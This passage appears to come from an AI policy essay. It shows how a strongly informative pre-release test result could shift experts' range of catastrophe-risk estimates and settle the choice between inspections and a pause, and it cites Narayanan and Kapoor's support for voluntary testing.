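In the example of the inspections and the pause, new evidence could be very valuable because it could settle the choice. Suppose that tests of a new AI system give a result that is 20 times as likely if the world is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't. The range of 0.1% to 10% then becomes about 2% to 69%, and the pause is the better choice across the whole range. If the result is instead 20 times as likely if the world isn't heading for catastrophe, the range becomes about 0.005% to 0.6%, and inspections are the better choice across the whole range. The first result settles the choice even though it leaves experts further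 apart in percentage points than before.

It is uncertain whether any test could be that informative, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect little evidence to change people's opinions about existential risk. They still support gathering it. Their 2026 essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, sets a higher standard of justification for precautionary restrictions but treats voluntary testing before release as relatively mild. They say such testing could give defenders more time to prepare for new capabilities. A government that puts the risk at 10% could also support voluntary testing, without first having to agree with Narayanan and Kapoor on the number.
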